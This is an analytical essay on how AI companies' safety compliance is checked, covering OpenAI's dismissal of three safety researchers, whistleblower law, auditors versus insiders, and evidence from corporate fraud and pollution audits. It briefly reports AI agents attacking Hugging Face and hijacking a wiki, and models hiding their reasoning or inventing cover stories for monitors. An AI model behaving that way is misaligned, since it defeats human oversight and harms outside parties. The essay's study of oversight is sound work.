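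The central facts are still in dispute. OpenAI has not publicly specified what information each researcher mishandled, who received it or which rule this broke. Employers often keep such details private, and a full account might reveal the information that OpenAI wants to protect. The company calls its policies clear, while the researchers say that it was still writing some of them. Dated copies of the policies would largely settle that disagreement. On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for talking to safety groups, and requested answers by 13 November.

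### Disclosure to private organisations

Casar and his colleagues call the three "apparent whistleblowers". The researchers don't use the word in their letter, where they defend themselves by saying they were doing authorised work. If they did pass on confidential information, whistleblower law would probably not help them. Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, explained in a post reprinted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) that California protects only disclosures to the government or the employer. Bullock knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations, and he thinks there "probably shouldn't be" one. He did not conclude that OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers, because he didn't know what they had shared or with whom.

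California law protects an OpenAI employee who tells the attorney general about a skipped test, but not one who tells a METR investigator whom OpenAI has invited to work in its offices. An employee who tells METR could gain protection by also telling a manager or an official, but OpenAI might still be able to dismiss her for what she told METR.

There are good reasons to leave private disclosures unprotected, though Bullock's post doesn't give his. Anyone can found a safety organisation, and some of its staff may later work for a competitor. A company that loses a secret has little control over where it goes next. A government agency has legal duties about how it handles a report, and can often act on it.

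Turner, Scorah and Koch, who have worked inside an AI company or who help whistleblowers, argue that under voluntary oversight a company shares only what it wants and hides the rest. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and they say it kept quiet about another incident until outside investigators found it. In their view, OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so.

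The charge of inconsistency is a bit hasty, because a company can agree to open its records to an evaluator and still object when an employee decides alone which records to hand over. OpenAI's slowness to disclose incidents is a better argument, because it shows that somebody outside the company needs a way to learn of them. But that could be a regulator, so it doesn't follow that employees should be free to disclose them to any private group they trust.

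A narrower rule could protect employees who answer questions from an evaluator that the company has appointed or the law requires, and that has promised confidentiality. This would remove most of the worries about private recipients, since the company would already have accepted this one. The Right to Warn letter called for something similar in 2024, a protected route to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Such a rule might have covered Korbak's conversations with METR, depending on what he told it. It would not obviously have covered Balesni's contacts with other organisations, and it would not have helped Wang.

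### What a company may keep secret

OpenAI can fairly keep its model designs, security weaknesses and customers' data from the public. An evaluator can often work with such material without publishing it. METR says companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in its wider Frontier Risk Report but had no editorial control. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let METR publish only thirty, so METR paraphrased some of the others. Readers lost some detail, but METR had seen the originals and could still base its conclusions on them.

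Designs that make a model harder to monitor are a more difficult case, because the trade secret is also the source of the danger. OpenAI has a strong claim to keep the technical design confidential, but a much weaker claim to hide that people can no longer monitor the model as well. It has already disclosed that monitoring is harder without disclosing the design, since Turner, Scorah and Koch cite OpenAI's own paper as showing this for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's complaint against Balesni is serious if he gave outsiders technical details of an unreleased design, but it is hard to see what secret he gave away if he told them only that monitoring was getting worse.

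OpenAI has much less reason to keep its rules on outside contact secret. Korbak and colleagues ask the company to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. Publishing those rules would reveal nothing about its models, and employees and evaluators would know what they may discuss.

### Why auditors need employees who can speak

METR's investigation depended on employees whom OpenAI could dismiss. The three researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak and to work as they did before. The researchers are not neutral, and their letter contains no independent evidence of this fear, but the fear is plausible whatever OpenAI's motives were. Even if Korbak did break a rule, colleagues who don't know which one will probably say less to the next evaluator.

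Employee-like access would solve only part of this problem. METR already had far more material than three people could read in the time available, and it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that made errors. It also needed OpenAI's staff to explain how they had compiled the records. An evaluator with access to even more records might depend more on employees to tell it where to look.

The researchers do not present insiders as a substitute for auditors. Their letter's first recommendation is that OpenAI keep its commitment to embed outside safety auditors in the company, and they worry that OpenAI will use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting auditors' access.

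Employees may also know about failures outside an auditor's remit. Constantin reports that the House Democrats, citing The New York Times, wrote in their letter that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. METR's investigation covered only events from 26 June onwards, and OpenAI did not mention the warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

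## What insiders and auditors have each uncovered

People disagree about how much to rely on insider disclosure and how much on external audits, and about what has to happen once somebody finds a breach. Hardly anyone seems to argue that disclosure should replace audits outright.

### Three positions

The case for insiders as the better check is that they come across evidence of wrongdoing in their normal work, while outsiders have to search for it among much that is irrelevant. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) make this argument in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, where they compare employees with securities regulators and lawyers. The Right to Warn letter made a similar claim about AI companies. California's lawmakers came closest to acting on this view when they kept the whistleblower protections in SB 53 and dropped the audits, though there is no sign that they did so because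 they trusted employees more than auditors.

Others want insiders to work alongside auditors. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, for example, had asked the company to embed outside auditors. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* argues that an independent review of whether a company follows its framework could increase compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends giving auditors deep, secure access to non-public information and having them examine how a company uses its models internally and makes decisions about safety. Audits have one clear advantage over insider disclosure, because an auditor can conclude that a company complied, while the absence of employee reports doesn't establish compliance.

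A third view is that neither insiders nor auditors will achieve much without a regulator that acts. Jeremy Kahn, a journalist quoted by Fortune (2024), called for "a regulator with enough expertise and authority to look over the shoulder" of AI companies. In a 2024 Washington Post article reprinted by the Sun Journal, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said that letting companies set their own safety standards was inherently risky. Turner, Scorah and Koch criticize the White House's voluntary commitments on the same grounds. This view is compatible with the other two, because a regulator still has to learn of a breach from someone.

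### Specific disclosures by insiders

The best-documented insider disclosure concerns GPT-4. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to review new models before release, but in 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without waiting for the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo described the test in a June 2024 New York Times article, which the NZ Herald reprinted. Platformer noted that Microsoft denied using GPT-4 in the test. Microsoft later confirmed that it had, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation.

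Madhyamam reports that Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about the India test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Another director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. An auditor with the safety board's records could have found both problems by comparing approvals with releases. Apparently nobody had asked an auditor to look, and the public heard about the test more than a year after it took place.

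The Washington Post's article was about GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. The launch was the company's first major chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Three people, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, said that safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests to meet the launch date and that OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing had begun. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, said one week had been enough to complete the tests but conceded that the schedule was "squeezed". The team had agreed with executives that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners.

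Critics and defenders of the tests thus agree that the testing took a single week. Whether OpenAI broke its framework is less clear, because no one quoted said that the framework required more time. An auditor would have had the same difficulty establishing a violation.

Insiders also disclosed how little computing power OpenAI gave its Superalignment team, which it created in 2023 to prevent the most extreme risks from future AI. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, another summary of the New Yorker's investigation, puts the actual share at 1% to 2%, often on the oldest hardware. These figures are second-hand and deserve some caution, though Fortune reported in 2024 that OpenAI had not given a key safety team the resources it had promised. The promise was separate from the company's safety framework, but an auditor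 could easily check such a claim against records of who used which machines.

All three stories reached the public through journalists. SB 53 would not have protected the employees who told them, even if it had been in force.

### General warnings

Insiders' general warnings have attracted more political attention than any of these specific disclosures. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, giving up his equity, and wrote on X that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) describes a broader reaction than the one to earlier warnings from AI company staff. But one senior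 Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

More than two dozen sources described similar fears to Mills in November (*AI employees sound alarm*, 2026). They said many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some feared executives would put profit first. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

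These warnings may well be correct, but they don't help much with verifying compliance, because they don't identify a rule that either company broke. A company can follow its framework fully and still build something dangerous. Some of Mills's sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. An auditor with access to those models could test that claim. If auditors don't have access, the public has to decide how far to trust anonymous employees.

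### What outsiders found without access

People with no access at all have also made discoveries. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, and independent researchers made this public. Nolan writes that OpenAI had reportedly known for months, while Turner, Scorah and Koch say it kept at least one incident quiet for weeks. OpenAI later announced that it had alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaviour by its agents.

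The researchers could presumably find the hijacking because it happened on a public website. It would have been much harder for them to discover that OpenAI had skipped a test on its own computers. The case also raises doubts about relying on insiders. Some OpenAI employees must have known about the wiki, and if any of them reported it to an authority, the public didn't hear about it.

Working from documents, the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Altman had said that the model was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. The Midas Project pointed out that the framework requires special safeguards at that level, in case a model behaves deceptively or sabotages safety research, and that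 OpenAI did not appear to have added them.

OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It admitted that its framework was ambiguous on this point and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI read the documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have settled the wording before the release. California's attorney general declined to say whether he was investigating.

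An insider or an auditor could help resolve this. OpenAI says that its internal Safety Advisory Group judged the model's ability to work independently. Minutes of that discussion might show whether the group already read the framework this way or adopted the reading because the safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI also concedes that it has no definitive test of this ability and relies on substitutes, so an auditor would need enough technical skill to judge whether the substitutes were good enough.

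### What auditors have found so far

No auditor appears to have reported publicly that an AI company broke its own safety framework. This is weak evidence about the value of audits, because auditors have had few chances to check. METR did not examine whether OpenAI had followed its framework when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Nolan's article on the dismissals, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it would let outside evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that outsiders do not make extensive use of non-public information in even the best current assessments of AI companies, although auditors in more established industries routinely do.

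Many assessments also don't examine whether a company complied with its own safety framework. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) distinguishes audits of a model, which offer the most direct view of its dangerous abilities, from audits of a company's governance, which cover more and stay useful for longer. Framework compliance is largely a matter of governance, so someone could expertly test whether a model can help build a weapon without learning whether the company ran its own tests on time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explicitly excludes regulatory compliance from its report on third-party assessments and stresses that such assessments complement a company's internal safety work rather than replace it.

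More audits should follow soon. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, commits them to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called its commitments "morally binding", which suggests that no court will enforce them. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before those standards are set. Illinois will require audits by law starting in 2028.

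### Evidence from corporate fraud

Fraud is a useful comparison because the record in AI is so short and researchers have counted how frauds are discovered. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, based on a regular survey of members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 workplace frauds from 143 countries and territories. Each respondent described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and external audits only about 2%, although 83% of the organisations had outside auditors for their financial statements.

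Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds. That is still about twelve times the share exposed by external auditors. But only 2% of the respondents were external auditors, against 22% who were internal auditors, which may have affected the cases they described. More importantly, ACFE studies fraud committed *against* an employer, and 90% of its cases involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets. An employee who reports that the company skipped a safety test is accusing the company, rather than helping it as an employee who reports a thief usually does.

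A 2010 study by Dyck and colleagues is a closer comparison because it deals with companies that allegedly deceived their investors. They started with class action lawsuits against large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and removed weak cases, which left 216 alleged frauds. They read about 800 news articles for each one to work out who first brought it to light. Employees did so in 17% of cases, the media and industry regulators in 13% each, auditors in 10% and the SEC in 7%. The gap between employees and auditors is much smaller than in ACFE's figures.

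The share of frauds that auditors revealed rose from 6% to 24% after a new US standard in 2002 gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the whistleblower protections Congress passed that year had any effect. Financial rewards seemed to matter more. People who expose fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30% of the money it recovers. Employees revealed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where such rewards are common, compared with 14% in other industries. SB 53 protects whistleblowers but offers no comparable reward.

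Of the employees who spoke up and gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client than those who stayed quiet.

The studies count only frauds that somebody detected, so they don't show that employees are better than auditors at finding breaches. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated how many frauds go undetected by studying the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited Enron. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined them closely. The study compared how often frauds that had begun before the collapse came to light at these companies and at others. It assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, which earlier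 research supports. It estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light, with a plausible range from 24% to 45%. The true figure could be lower, since even the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds. Nobody knows whether employees or auditors would have been better at finding the undetected ones.

Financial auditors are also not mainly looking for fraud. ACFE notes that companies typically have audits for other purposes too, often because a regulator requires them. An auditor hired to check whether an AI company ran the tests in its framework would have a narrower task and might find more. The rise in auditors' share after 2002 supports this, though the period also included the Enron scandal, which made people more suspicious.

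### Auditors paid by the companies they check

Auditors may look in the right place and still have reasons not to report what they find. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Plants often paid less for an audit than proper measurements would have cost, so some auditors were probably making up their readings.

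The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose half the plants in each of two regions for a new system. They assigned an auditor to each one and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports were accurate. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

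Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Under the new one, auditors were 80% less likely to make a false report. The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive accurate figures. The researchers introduced all the changes together, so they can't say which one mattered most.

Audits of AI companies can be harder to check than pollution audits, because an engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again, while two honest auditors might disagree about whether a company's safeguards were adequate. But the auditor's incentive is similar, since a company that signed the Accord and picks its own auditor can pick another the next year if it dislikes the report. Employees could perhaps do part of the work of Gujarat's engineers, because an auditor has more reason to write a true report when they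 know that the company's staff can safely contradict a false one.

### How much silence is worth

The absence of employee reports is better evidence that a company has complied when employees are more likely to report a breach. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 20 people would know if a company broke its framework, and that each would independently report it with probability *p*. The chance of at least one report is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^20. If *p* is 5%, the chance is 64%. If people are more afraid and *p* is 1%, it is 18%.

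Suppose also that an outsider initially puts the chance of a breach at 20%, and that when there is no breach, someone mistakenly reports one 5% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the following results.

| Chance that each person reports a breach | Chance of at least one report if there is a breach | Chance of a breach if nobody reports | Chance of a breach if somebody reports |
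|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 9% | 76% |
| 1% | 18% | 18% | 48% |

Silence from employees who are willing to speak up is fairly reassuring, because it lowers the estimated chance of a breach by more than half. When employees are afraid to speak, silence hardly changes that estimate, so it is weak evidence of compliance. A company that frightens its staff therefore makes its own good record harder to believe.

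The formula assumes that employees decide independently whether to speak up, which is optimistic. Employees of one company hear about the same dismissals and often get advice from the same lawyers, so they may all stay silent for the same reason. Each additional person who knows about the breach would then raise the chance of disclosure by less than the formula implies.

An audit can make up for some of this. Suppose an auditor would find the breach 60% of the time and wrongly report one 5% of the time. If fearful staff stay silent and the auditor also reports nothing, the chance of a breach falls from 18% to about 8%. But METR relied heavily on what OpenAI's researchers told it. If fear also made employees guarded with the auditor, halving the auditor's chance of finding the breach to 30%, a clean audit would lower the chance of a breach only to about 14%.
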